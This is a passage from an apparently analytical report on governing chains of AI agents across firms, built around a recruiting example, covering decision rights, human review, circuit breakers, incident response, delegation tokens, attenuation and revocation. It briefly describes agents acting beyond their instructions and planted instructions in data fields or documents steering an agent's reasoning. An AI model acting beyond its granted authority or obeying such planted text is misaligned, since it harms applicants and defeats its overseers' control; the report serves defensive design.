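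A public authority might be able to reconstruct what happened. Gardhouse and colleagues describe broad powers for the national bodies that enforce the Act, including investigations and unannounced inspections. Such a body could compare the records of all three firms, but it would first need a reason to investigate, and a single rejection is unlikely to be enough. To find problems sooner, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. This could reveal a fault that recurs across many employers, if the reports contain enough detail about individual agents and the services they call.

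## Who should decide, own and be able to stop what at each hand-off?

Under the Colorado and EU laws, the employer may have to answer for a rejection that C's mistake caused, but neither law gives it a clear right to stop C or read C's records. The three firms could agree on such rights themselves, but they would first have to work out which decisions come up at each hand-off and who should make them.

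### Decision rights

A decision right is the recognised power of a named party to make a particular decision. A manager with the right to approve invoices up to $5,000 can do so without asking anyone, and everyone else in the company knows whose approval they need.

The idea has a long history in the study of companies. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. The paper argues that when decision-makers bear little of the financial consequences, successful organisations separate proposing and carrying out from ratifying and monitoring. In a large company, managers do the former and the board does the latter. An AI agent bears no financial consequences, so the argument seems to apply to it especially well. If B proposes to use C, someone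 other than B should approve. Reid and colleagues count this separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents.

In *IT Governance* (2004), Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross applied decision rights to computing, using a matrix that records who contributes information to each type of decision and who makes it. The method suits a delegation chain quite well. However, a company's chief executive can fill in the matrix and settle arguments about it, while nobody has that authority across the employer, the screening firm and the verification firm.

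It also helps to identify which step is the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In the version of the recruiting example with automatic rejections, C returns "not verified", B recommends against the applicant with a score of 45, A decides to reject her, and an email carries out the decision. If C's answer always pushes the score below the cut-off, C can in effect reject applicants, though no manager gave it that power.

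### Nine rights for a delegation chain

A delegation chain needs at least nine decision rights. Before work starts, somebody has to grant authority by deciding what B may spend and which data it may use. Somebody at the screening firm has to accept or refuse the task. Somebody also has to decide whether B may sub-delegate part of the work to C.

Agents are not good at refusing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In their account, current models comply with any request that does not clearly violate their safety training or system instructions. Reid and colleagues add that an agent receiving a task tends to assume that somebody further up the chain has approved it. C would therefore probably process B's request even if the employer had forbidden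 B to pass on dates of birth. The verification firm could set conditions in advance, such as requiring C to refuse any request without evidence of the original client's permission.

Four more rights matter while the work is under way: committing the principal, for example by promising a payment in its name; changing the terms, such as the deadline or the list of data fields; suspending the work; and withdrawing the agent's authority. Suspension leaves the agent's authority in place. It is usually the better first response to a suspected fault because it is easier to undo. Withdrawal prevents new actions, provided that notice reaches every agent in the chain.

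The other two rights are to inspect records and to order a remedy, such as a repeated check, a refund or the deletion of data.

People should hold all nine rights, though agents can exercise many of them. For example, B can accept a routine job that meets conditions set by a manager at the screening firm. The manager answers for the acceptance, even without having seen the job.

### Agents, processes and the space between firms

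Decision rights are easier to allocate when it is clear who owns what. The owner of an agent maintains it, sets its limits and answers for its actions. The owner of a business process answers for the work the agent does. These can be different people even within one firm. The screening firm's technical team might own B while its operations manager owns the process of checking applicants. If B follows its instructions but the instructions fail everyone who has changed their surname, the operations manager has to change the process, because the technical team has nothing to repair.

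A third kind of ownership covers the infrastructure between organisations, such as the channel that carries messages between agents, the register that shows which company runs which agent, the common reference number for a job, and any joint log. Several controls that Reid and colleagues recommend depend on it. One is taint tracing, which tags each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keeps the tag through every later stage. If an applicant planted an instruction in the degree name field, investigators could use the tag to trace it back to the application form. But this works only if all three firms preserve the tags, and somebody has to define the format and check that they do.

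In the recruiting example, nobody has that job. Each firm has what it needs for its own link, so the gap becomes visible only after a failure that involves all three. Whoever built a joint log would pay for it, but everyone would benefit. Owning the log would also bring power and liability, because the owner could see how many checks the other firms performed and at what price, and those firms might blame the owner if an entry went missing. A firm could reasonably conclude that it is better off without the log.

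Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover every event, so it matters who has the residual control rights, meaning the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Normally the asset's owner has them. For example, if the contract for a warehouse does not cover weekend access, the warehouse's owner decides. But if a joint log has no owner and the contracts do not specify who may search it, nobody has the power to decide.

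A marketplace can solve this by owning the infrastructure, as Sber does with GigaNetwork. Participants then know whom to ask for a log or a suspension, but they depend on an operator that can change the rules or exclude them.

### Who holds which right in the recruiting example?

Suppose the responsible people are the employer's recruitment manager, the screening firm's operations manager and the verification firm's service manager. The table shows who holds each right. "Open" marks a right that none of the voluntary frameworks or AI laws discussed so far appears to assign, and the holder listed after it is a suggestion. The other entries follow from each firm's control over its own agent or from an ordinary contract between the two firms. The sub-delegation row covers whether the agent that receives the task may pass it on.

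| Right | Hand-off from A to B | Hand-off from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant authority** | Recruitment manager | Operations manager, within the employer's limits |
| **Accept the task** | Operations manager | Service manager |
| **Sub-delegate** | Open: operations manager, if the recruitment manager consents | Open: service manager, if both other managers consent |
| **Commit the principal** | Recruitment manager, through A, up to $2,000 | Operations manager, through B, up to $800 |
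| **Change the terms** | Recruitment and operations managers together | Operations and service managers together. Open: recruitment manager's veto over new uses of data |
| **Suspend the work** | Operations manager, at the recruitment manager's request | Service manager, at the operations manager's request. Open: recruitment manager's power to halt C |
| **Withdraw authority** | Recruitment manager | Operations manager. Open: recruitment manager |
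| **Inspect records** | Open: recruitment manager | Open: operations manager and recruitment manager |
| **Order a remedy** | Recruitment manager | Operations manager. Open: recruitment manager |

Most of the open powers concern the employer and C, which have no contract with each other. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fills some of the gaps. A firm that handles personal data purely on a customer's instructions must get the customer's written authorisation before it brings in another firm, and must submit to audits by the customer. These rules would help the employer if the screening firm counted as such a firm, but that is debatable if it decides for itself how to check and score applicants.

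The most serious gap is probably that the employer cannot halt C itself, because a request that passes through the screening firm may arrive after C has finished. But C serves dozens of screening firms, so an employer with a general power to switch it off could stop everyone else's checks. It would be enough to let the recruitment manager order C to stop work on these 200 applicants, while the service manager kept control over C.

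Even this narrow right needs supporting rules. The verification firm has never dealt with the employer, so it needs a way to check that an order really comes from them. Otherwise a rival could halt the job by pretending to be the employer. The firms also have to agree on who pays for the time lost to a false alarm.

### Confirming the terms before work begins

A right is useful only if its holder gets a chance to exercise it. If the recruitment manager first hears of C from the report on day nine, the power to halt C is worthless. The firms therefore need intervention points, places in the process where a named party can pause, change, refuse or reverse an action.

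The earliest point is before either side commits. A and B can each restate the task, deadline, permitted data and budget, and neither starts until the two versions match. B and C can do the same. Any firm can require this of its own agent, and the direct overhead is a few messages.

The firms should exchange worked cases as well as definitions, because matching their terms would not reveal the two meanings of "verified". B could send C five invented applicants, including one who shares a name with a real graduate and one who graduated under a different surname. A person could then compare C's answers with those the screening firm expects. This would expose both mistakes in the recruiting example, but only because someone had thought of those cases beforehand.

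The agents might also fail to raise doubts. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can lead a senior person to leave too much unsaid and a junior one not to speak up. They suggest that an agent trained to be agreeable and follow instructions may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request. A confirmation step should therefore require the receiving agent to list what it finds unclear, since a simple "yes" provides little information.

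### Human review above a threshold

Reid and colleagues recommend that a deploying organisation require an agent to get its principal's explicit approval before committing to an irreversible or high-value transaction. Each firm can impose this on its own agent. The employer can make A wait for a recruiter's approval, but it cannot make B wait unless its contract with the screening firm allows this.

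Payment size is a poor trigger for approval here. If the screening firm requires approval only for payments above $1,000, B can pay C $800 without review, even though that hand-off sends 200 people's personal details to another company. It would be more sensible for B to ask for approval before it sends personal data to a new recipient, and for A to ask before it rejects somebody because of a failed check.

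Review also takes up people's time, and a simple formula gives the number of reviewers:

reviewers = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ minutes of review each person can do per hour

Suppose C returns 600 results an hour across all its customers. A reviewer needs three minutes for each result and can concentrate for 45 minutes of every hour. Reviewing everything therefore takes 600 × 3 ÷ 45 = 40 people. Each reviewer completes 15 reviews an hour, so at a wage of $30 an hour one review costs $2, half of the $4 that B pays per applicant.

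If people review only the results marked "not verified", and these are 5% of the total, the firm needs two people to handle 30 reviews an hour, and the average cost falls to ten cents per applicant. But two reviewers would have no slack, so a queue would build up whenever results arrived in a burst. They would also never see the applicant whom C wrongly passed because she shared a name with a real graduate.

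A single employer has much less to review. Reviewing all 200 applicants at three minutes each takes ten hours, which a recruiter can manage within the ten days. Pressure on human review comes mainly from firms such as C's, which serve many customers at once.

### Can people keep pace?

The objection to human approval is that agents can work much faster than C does in this example. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter on AI and data, reports about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days in the Hugging Face intrusion, or roughly 163 an hour. With the same assumptions about reviewers, OpenAI would have needed 11 people on duty at all times to approve every action. Most of the actions were presumably too minor to need approval, but a reviewer cannot always tell in advance which ones are minor.

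Reid and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that oversight designed for human speed becomes saturated and conclude that it must shift towards guardrails and controls that can scale. Tomašev and colleagues connect the problem to "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, this is the number one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. This number depends on the task, so a single ratio of reviewers to agents would not suit every firm.

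Several alternatives work at machine speed, but each has a weakness:

- Software can enforce fixed limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. These are reliable for the risks that somebody anticipated. C's mistake about surnames breaks no limit.
- An AI system can review another agent's work. As Vaid's experiments showed, this can be very accurate when the rule is clear. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share blind spots, and the reviewer may not see the records of the other firms.
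- Agents can ask for help when a request is ambiguous. Tomašev and colleagues argue for this, but the agent has to notice the ambiguity first, and frequent questions would fill up the reviewers' queue again.
- People can check a random sample after the fact. Suppose a fault affects 50 of 5,000 results and a reviewer samples 2% of them. More than a third of the time, the sample will not contain a single faulty result.

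The objection is convincing against approving every action, but much weaker against approving a few well-chosen ones. The recruitment manager grants authority once per job, approves C once and seldom changes the data terms. People can keep pace with these decisions, and the decisions determine much of what can go wrong later. Software limits, AI reviewers and sampling can cover the individual checks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if a task is so sensitive that people have to supervise every step, the cost of monitoring could make a human delegate cheaper than an AI one.

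### Waiting before an action becomes final

A waiting period creates less work for reviewers, because they only have to act if somebody objects. Suppose A holds each rejection for three working days and tells the applicant that a degree check has failed. The graduate who changed her surname knows that she has a degree, so she can spot the error more easily than anyone at the three firms. She can send in her diploma before the rejection becomes final. The employer can arrange this alone, since it controls A.

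A waiting period between firms needs an agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation windows for high-value commitments, named arbitrators, and rules about what counts as evidence. The screening firm could then cancel its order with the verification firm within, say, two days. Reid and colleagues note that parties can contest or unwind a bad agreement this way only at human speed. If the verification firm has already paid universities for their records when the order is cancelled, the contract also has to specify who bears that cost.

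Waiting periods add up along a chain. A two-day window between B and C and a three-day hold on rejections use up half of the ten days. The applicant might also fail to read her email in time, or the employer might fill its interview slots while it waits.

More fundamentally, a waiting period is little use for an action that can't be undone. Once B has sent the 200 dates of birth, cancelling the order does not delete them from the systems at C's firm. B should send the terms first and hold back the personal data until the cancellation window has closed.

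### Pausing many agents at once

If a university's new way of listing joint degrees makes C fail its graduates, the right response may be to pause all checks involving that university, whichever employer ordered them.

Reid and colleagues describe automatic circuit breakers for shared resources. The infrastructure first slows the agents down when their total use passes a limit, and it can eventually pause the whole system. They want to hide the exact triggers from participants so that agents do not learn to stay just below them. For pricing, they suggest that a marketplace monitor all sellers for matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents involved.

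Such pauses require somebody who can see all the agents and can stop them. A marketplace operator can do both. In the recruiting example, the verification firm comes closest, because all of C's results pass through it. If failed checks for one university rose from 3% to 30% in a day, the firm's service manager could hold those results until someone had called the university. But the firm cannot see its competitors' results. A monitor for the whole market would need data from all the verification firms, and they might not want to share it. Reid and colleagues think a shared agreement should make data sharing compulsory where collusion is a risk, because firms that profit from collusion have no reason to volunteer their data.

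A stop harms everyone whose work it interrupts, including firms that did nothing wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that operators who fail to grasp how far an incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. For C, that could mean being able to pause one university or customer separately.

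Circuit breakers can also miss gradual changes. If the share of failed checks rises by half a percentage point a month, it may never cross a limit that the firm set to catch sudden jumps. Hidden triggers also make it harder for honest participants to understand why their agents have stopped.

### Responding to an incident together

When a failure gets past all these points, the three firms have to investigate it together. Some preparation would make this much easier:

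- Each firm names a contact who can suspend its agent on the same day.
- All the records use one reference number for the job.
- From the first alarm, no firm deletes its logs.
- One firm leads the investigation and tells the people affected. The employer is the natural choice, since the applicants already know it.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable record with one entry for each hand-off between agents, which would give investigators a common starting point. Saul recommends that, before anything goes wrong, organisations also catalogue their delegation tokens, the digital credentials that carry passed-on authority.

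The firms would have to pay for on-call staff and practice drills. A long-term contract covering thousands of checks might justify that cost, but a single $2,000 job would not. Cooperation can still fail if a firm's lawyers worry that its logs will support a claim against it, and it can fail completely if nobody knows whose agent caused the damage.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers agents that go beyond their instructions. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance recommends that operators limit agents' access and communication, build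 ways to block or terminate the agents quickly, run drills, and verify that containment works before letting the agents resume.

That last practice raises the question of who may restart an agent in a delegation chain. The service manager might consider C fixed while the operations manager still has doubts. A reasonable rule would let C return to a job only when whoever ordered the halt agrees.

The guidance is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An unauthorised payment or message to an outsider can qualify. But NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat an attacker's planted instruction as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was then following an instruction. C's mistake about surnames would not qualify either, because C did what its firm had set it up to do. Many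 failures between firms are therefore outside the guidance's main subject, though its advice on logs and drills would still help.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article on the news site TechRadar, criticises the playbook for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This is only partly fair, because the agencies advise operators to create a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. An organisation that spotted a suspicious agent could use such a channel to alert the operator directly.

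Still, a channel helps only those who know which operator to contact, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward. The practices are also voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent. They give an outsider no right to see the operator's logs or order a halt. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued guidance to help government agencies and critical infrastructure defend against AI-fuelled attacks. The guidance may help a victim limit the damage, but it does not oblige the agent's operator to cooperate.

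NIST recognises that the division of responsibilities is unfinished. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating its general guidelines on incident response, improving information sharing, and clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users". Those three roles do not cover Hugging Face in the intrusion it suffered or the 200 applicants in the recruiting example.

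## How can authority be passed along a chain, limited and withdrawn?

Even if the three firms in the recruiting example have agreed who holds each decision right, C's software still has to distinguish genuine permissions from false ones. C has never dealt with the employer, and B's assurance that the employer approves is weak evidence because any program can generate such a statement.

Digital signatures provide better evidence. An agent, or the software around it, holds a private key, and its firm publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

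### Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

With signatures, the hand-off from B to C could work like this:

1. B proves who it is. C sends B a random number, B signs it, and C checks the signature against B's public key. A credential signed by the screening firm links that key to the firm.
2. B shows whom it acts for. It presents two delegation tokens, which are short signed statements of authority. The recruitment manager signed one for A, and A signed the other for B.
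3. B passes on part of its authority. It signs a third token, which specifies what C may do and until when, and attaches the other two.
4. C checks the chain. Every signature must be valid, and each token must belong to the agent that signed the next one. No token may grant more than the one before it, and none may have expired.

Together, the three tokens record every delegator: the manager, A and B. Each token should also specify the key of the agent that may use it. Otherwise, anyone who copies the token can use it.

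These checks establish which key B controls and which firm answers for it, but not which model B runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a digital fingerprint of the model and records of the agent's behaviour to the agent's identity. In its example, a trading agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds. When this rises to 280, the system raises an alert because somebody may have swapped the model. A swap that changed the response time by less than 45 milliseconds would not trigger the alert.

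B also works for many employers. If it uses one account for all of them, the log will record that B requested a degree record, but not for which employer. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linking it to a named owner, and recording the principal for every task. They think mature standards already make this possible, at least inside one organisation.

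Having many clients could also turn B into a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Suppose a rival employer has already paid B to check one of the same applicants, and A asks for that report. B can open the file, but it should refuse the request because A's token covers only the employer's own checks. Language-model agents are prone to this mistake because they tend to assume that somebody has already approved a request. Reid and colleagues therefore want agents to recheck authority at every privileged action, especially after a hand-off or a delay.

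A full record of delegators would let C learn which company is hiring, which the screening firm may want to keep confidential for commercial reasons. Ramil and colleagues' design lets an agent disclose only selected attributes, so the employer could perhaps appear under a pseudonym. Somebody would then have to keep a list of the real names, or the record would be of little use when an applicant complained.

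### When the other firm uses a different identity system

C can check the chain only if it can read the tokens and has a reason to trust whoever signed them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST, lists some of the systems firms could use for agents. OAuth issues tokens that grant access, OpenID Connect passes on information about who has logged in, and SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running software. The project proposed in the paper concentrates on agents inside enterprises, and its initial phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

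Suppose the screening firm uses OAuth and the verification firm uses decentralised identifiers, which agents generate from their own public keys without a central registrar. Even if B's token is valid, C's software may not recognise its format or the server that signed it. The permissions may not match either, for example if one system has "education check" and the other has "degree lookup".

The verification firm could add the screening firm's server to its list of trusted issuers. This is easy enough for two firms with a contract, but C also has to check the employer's signature, and the screening firm may have hundreds of employers as clients.

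A gateway could instead check B's token and issue an equivalent one in C's system. C would then depend on the gateway to translate the permissions correctly. Unless the gateway copied the earlier tokens into the new one, the record of the employer's permission would end at the gateway.

Decentralised identifiers let anyone check a signature without a shared login server. But anyone can create an identifier, so somebody C trusts still has to confirm that this one belongs to the screening firm. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by naming the trusted issuer in the policy. C's policy could accept an employer's consent only if a specified authority had signed it, and the software would discard a credential from anyone else.

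The three firms might end up with incompatible systems without choosing to. Reid and colleagues warn that participants may be unable to use the same infrastructure if some build their agents with Microsoft's tools and others with Amazon's or Google's, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting the vendors' identity systems.

### Working out what C may do

Once C can read the chain, it has to work out what the tokens permit. The rule is attenuation: authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. Let H be the set of things the delegator may do, and G the set of things it tries to grant. The recipient's authority, R, is whatever appears in both:

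R = H ∩ G

Each hop, meaning each grant of authority, repeats the calculation. If the manager starts with authority R₀ and the three tokens grant G₁, G₂ and G₃, then C's authority is

R₃ = R₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃

Any permission the manager withheld from A is missing from G₁ and therefore from the result, whatever B writes in its own token. The table shows what happens if B grants permissions carelessly.

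| | B holds | B tries to grant | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data fields** | Name, date of birth, degree, university, year of graduation, most recent employer | Name, date of birth, degree, university, year of graduation, home address | Name, date of birth, degree, university, year of graduation |
| **Purpose** | Background checks for this job | Degree checks for this job; building a database of graduates | Degree checks for this job |
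| **Expiry** | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 10 |

Software can enforce some of these limits better than others. The screening firm can enforce the list of fields before any data leaves. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent works only with placeholders, and separate software inserts the real values that the recipient is allowed to receive. If B put the placeholder for a home address in its message to C, the software would not fill it in.

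The expiry date is also fairly easy to enforce, because a server can check it whenever C presents its token, but expiry does not delete data C already has. Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce. Software can compare the stated purpose with the permitted one, but once C's firm has the names and dates of birth, no token can stop its staff from copying them into a database.

A token can also limit how many times authority can be passed on. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes this among six types of delegation. A depth limit of zero prevents an agent from delegating onward, and a limit of one allows one further level of delegation. The employer could set B's limit to one, so that B could use C but C could not bring in anybody else. Another type, group delegation, takes effect only when several principals approve it. This would suit B's use of C if the employer and the screening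 firm both had to consent.

The formula works only if the firms describe permissions in comparable terms. Software cannot intersect "education check" with "degree lookup" until somebody decides whether one includes the other. Ibrahim and Li accept that which permissions include which varies by field. Joshi and colleagues use formal hierarchies of concepts, so if a degree record counts as a type of education record, a ban on sharing education records automatically covers degree records. The three firms would still have to adopt the same hierarchy.

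Darapaneni and colleagues use a model, rather than observations of real agents, to estimate how much attenuation could help in a chain of eight hops. When agents use whatever permissions they have, 48.7% of modelled tasks include an action outside the intended scope. Attenuation reduces this to 3.16%, and software that also enforces the limits reduces it to 0.32%. The 48.7% follows from an 8% chance of overstepping at each hop (1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.487), so it is only as reliable as that 8%. The model makes it plausible that small risks add up along a chain and that narrower permissions help, but real chains could benefit much more or much less.

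### Why attenuation does not bound a budget

Attenuation does not properly control a spending limit. Suppose B has a limit of $2,000 and starts three sub-agents to deal with different universities, giving each a limit of $2,000. Each sub-agent's limit respects the rule because it is no higher than B's own, but together they can spend $6,000 of the employer's money. If each of them starts three more on the same terms, the nine new agents can spend $18,000.

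This happens because attenuation compares each agent's authority with its delegator's but never adds up the authority of agents working in parallel. That is acceptable for permission to read a date of birth, which several agents can share without using it up, although every extra copy of the data increases the risk of a leak. It is not acceptable for a budget, because a dollar spent by one agent is no longer available to the others. Darapaneni and colleagues set a similar case as an exercise, in which two agents each stay within their own limit but together exceed what their deployer authorised.

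Even one sub-agent can overspend this way when it orders from several firms. If it shows the same $2,000 token to three verification firms, each sees a valid limit but can't see the orders placed with the other two.

One remedy is to split the budget. The limits B hands out, plus whatever it keeps for itself, must add up to no more than it holds:

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + B's own share ≤ $2,000

In the original example, B split the budget by giving C $800. But B's software must also cut B's own limit to $1,200, or the two agents could still spend $2,800 between them. After a split, the agents do not need to coordinate, so this method suits separate firms. The drawback is that one agent may have to stop because it is $50 short while another finishes with $300 unspent.

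The other remedy is a shared balance. Before buying anything, an agent reserves the price with whoever keeps the balance, and the keeper refuses if too little money remains. The keeper must check and deduct in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could each see that $500 is left, each place a $500 order, and together overspend by $500. If an agent crashes before buying anything, the keeper also has to release the money it reserved.

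A shared balance lets the agents use the whole budget, but they cannot buy anything while it is unavailable, and whoever runs it can see everyone's purchases. Inside the screening firm, these drawbacks are probably minor. Across three firms, somebody would have to run the balance and the others would have to trust them, so splitting the money seems more sensible for a $2,000 job.

Other quantities have the same problem. If B may send 100 queries an hour to a university's records office and copies that limit to ten sub-agents, the office could receive 1,000 queries an hour. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide limits on how many sub-agents run at once, how many requests they send and how many resources they use.

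### Withdrawing authority

An agent's spending limit may change while it is working. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems delay the negotiation for several days, during which the company realises that it meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

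The agent had the authority when it checked, so attenuation alone would not have prevented this, but a second check immediately before the purchase would have. A person's approval before the deal could also have caught the mistake, and a cancellation window would have let the company back out afterwards. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that changing or revoking a permission during a task has to interrupt the agents already at work.

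If agents check with the issuer before every action, a withdrawal takes effect almost immediately, but work stops whenever the issuer is unreachable. A common compromise is to grant authority through tokens that expire quickly, so that the issuer can withdraw it by refusing to renew them. Withdrawal can take longer if a token remains valid after the token it was derived from expires.

Suppose every token lasts 15 minutes and the chain has three hops: from the manager to A, from A to B, and from B to C. The manager withdraws A's authority just after A has received a new token. If each agent can issue a fresh, full-length token for as long as its own is valid, the worst case is this:

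- A's token lasts until minute 15. Just before it expires, A issues a new token to B.
- B's token lasts until almost minute 30. Just before it expires, B issues a new token to C.
- C's token lasts until almost minute 45.

C can therefore keep working for up to 45 minutes after the manager withdraws the authority behind its work. With n hops and tokens that last T minutes, the delay can reach n × T minutes. If no token can expire later than its parent, all three expire by minute 15, and adding more hops doesn't extend that limit. This is attenuation applied to time, because C's token expires when B's does, or sooner if B chose an earlier time.

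The difference could decide whether withdrawing authority has any effect. At 600 results an hour, C could check all 200 applicants in 20 minutes if it worked on nothing else. If the manager withdrew authority just as C started, a 45-minute delay would give C time to finish, while a 15-minute delay would leave at least 50 applicants unchecked.

Shorter tokens would reduce the delay further, but the firms would have to renew them more often. With 15-minute tokens, C alone already needs 576 of them over its six days, and issuing each one depends on the systems further up the chain. If the employer's server failed for 20 minutes, C would have to stop even though nobody wanted it to.

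Stopping B also does not automatically stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, and that each agent have a limited lifespan in case the signal fails. The screening firm can build this for its own agents, but the signal will stop C only if the verification firm has set up its systems to obey it. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, could help organisations update and revoke agents' identities. Revoking B's identity would stop it from making new requests, but would not cancel the ones C had already accepted.

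### What the research designs prove and measure

Several research groups have designed systems to enforce rules like these. Ibrahim and Li, at Huawei's research centre in Germany, store delegations in a live graph on a server instead of fixing permissions inside tokens. The graph connects people, agents and resources, and each link can carry conditions such as an expiry time. When an agent tries to open a file, the server checks whether the current links allow it. If somebody removes a necessary link, the next check fails, so nobody has to wait for a token to expire.

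They prove that an agent can get access to a resource only if a person has permission to use it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource. They also prove that adding agents in this way leaves people's existing permissions unchanged.

This is weaker than the attenuation formula in one respect. The proof requires the person at the start of the chain to have the permission, but not every agent in between. Suppose the recruitment manager can open two folders and B's session covers only one. Under the paper's basic rules, C could open the other folder if somebody gave C a session covering it, even though B could not. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation to future work.

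Joshi and colleagues' system, AgenticRei, can express more kinds of rule. Besides permissions and prohibitions, it supports obligations that follow from a permitted action, waivers of those obligations, and priorities for when rules conflict. In one example, an agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from a specified treasury authority, and must then file a report unless the recipient is exempt. The system intercepts each action or message and looks up the rules that apply, without relying on the language model to follow them.

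This suits the conditions that should accompany applicants' data. The employer could permit C to use dates of birth, prohibit it from sharing them, and oblige it to delete them within 30 days unless an applicant disputes the result. The system can record the duty and track the deadline, but it can't make the verification firm delete anything. Joshi and colleagues propose signed receipts as evidence, though a receipt for deletion would show only that the firm claims to have deleted the data.

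Ramil and colleagues use decentralised identity. An agent's owner signs a credential that grants a permission for a fixed period. Software on a shared ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly, carries out an action only if the owner and the delegation are on record and the permission has not expired or been revoked. They prove that the software enforces these conditions as long as fewer than a third of the ledger's computers are faulty.

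The paper also addresses the gap between checking a permission and acting on it. An agent might submit a payment moments before its owner revokes its authority, and the payment could go through first. In the paper's example, trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about four minutes to become final, so the owner has roughly nine minutes to react, which is little time for a person but a long delay for an agent. The design covers only delegation from a person to an agent that the person owns. The employer does not own C, so under the paper's definition it could not authorise C at all.

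| | Compositional authorisation | Permissions and obligations | Decentralised identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Ibrahim and Li | Joshi and colleagues | Ramil and colleagues |
| **Where the rules are** | Live graph on a server | Rule engine outside the model | Signed credentials and a shared ledger |
| **What the paper proves** | Access requires an authorised person, a valid chain and an active session | No formal proof | An action requires a current, unrevoked delegation |
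| **Speed** | Median check under 7 milliseconds | Under 10 milliseconds per decision | Not measured |
| **Needed between firms** | One trusted central system | A common root of trust | A ledger that all the firms accept |

Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle, although the tests are limited. Ibrahim and Li used artificial data with up to 1,200 users and chains of at most three hops. In their largest tests, adding agents roughly doubled the mean time for a check but raised the median much less, so some checks were considerably slower. Joshi and colleagues' measurements are preliminary, come from a single machine and use simulated credential checks. Neither study tested three companies with separate servers, where network delays and outages would probably matter more.

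All three designs also work only if the agent's actions pass through the checkpoint. A ledger can block a payment from a wallet it controls, but not an email containing a date of birth. The verification firm runs C and decides which requests go through which software. The employer would have to trust that firm, or obtain a right to inspect its systems, before relying on a proof about them.

### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

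Suppose C has a valid chain of tokens, uses only the five permitted fields, finishes before the expiry date and charges $4 per applicant, but returns "not verified" for the graduate who changed her surname. This action is fully authorised, but the employer did not want to lose a qualified applicant.

None of the three designs proves that a permitted action matches the principal's intent. Ibrahim and Li describe a document that contains a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. The agent reading the document has no permission to publish, so the attack fails. But the instruction can still influence the agent's reasoning, and therefore how it uses the permissions it does have. In the recruiting example, text planted in the degree field could lead B to give an applicant a high score, which B is permitted to do.

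Joshi and colleagues say their system does not protect the agent's reasoning. They compare it to an operating system's access controls, which limit what a malicious program can do but don't stop somebody from being tricked into running it. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, agents drift away from the task in 34% of eight-hop tasks, and authority controls do not change that rate. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. Even with a good answer, somebody would still have to check whether the agent's stated intent matched what its principal wanted.

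This is difficult partly because a proof needs something precise to compare the action with. "Find out whether these people have the degrees they claim" is much less precise than a list of five data fields, and the employer may not have thought about changed surnames when it wrote the request. The employer could add a rule that C must search under former names before returning "not verified". But A's request does not include former names among the permitted fields, so attenuation would correctly stop B from giving C the names it needed to follow that rule.

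## Which standards for delegation between organisations exist or are being written?

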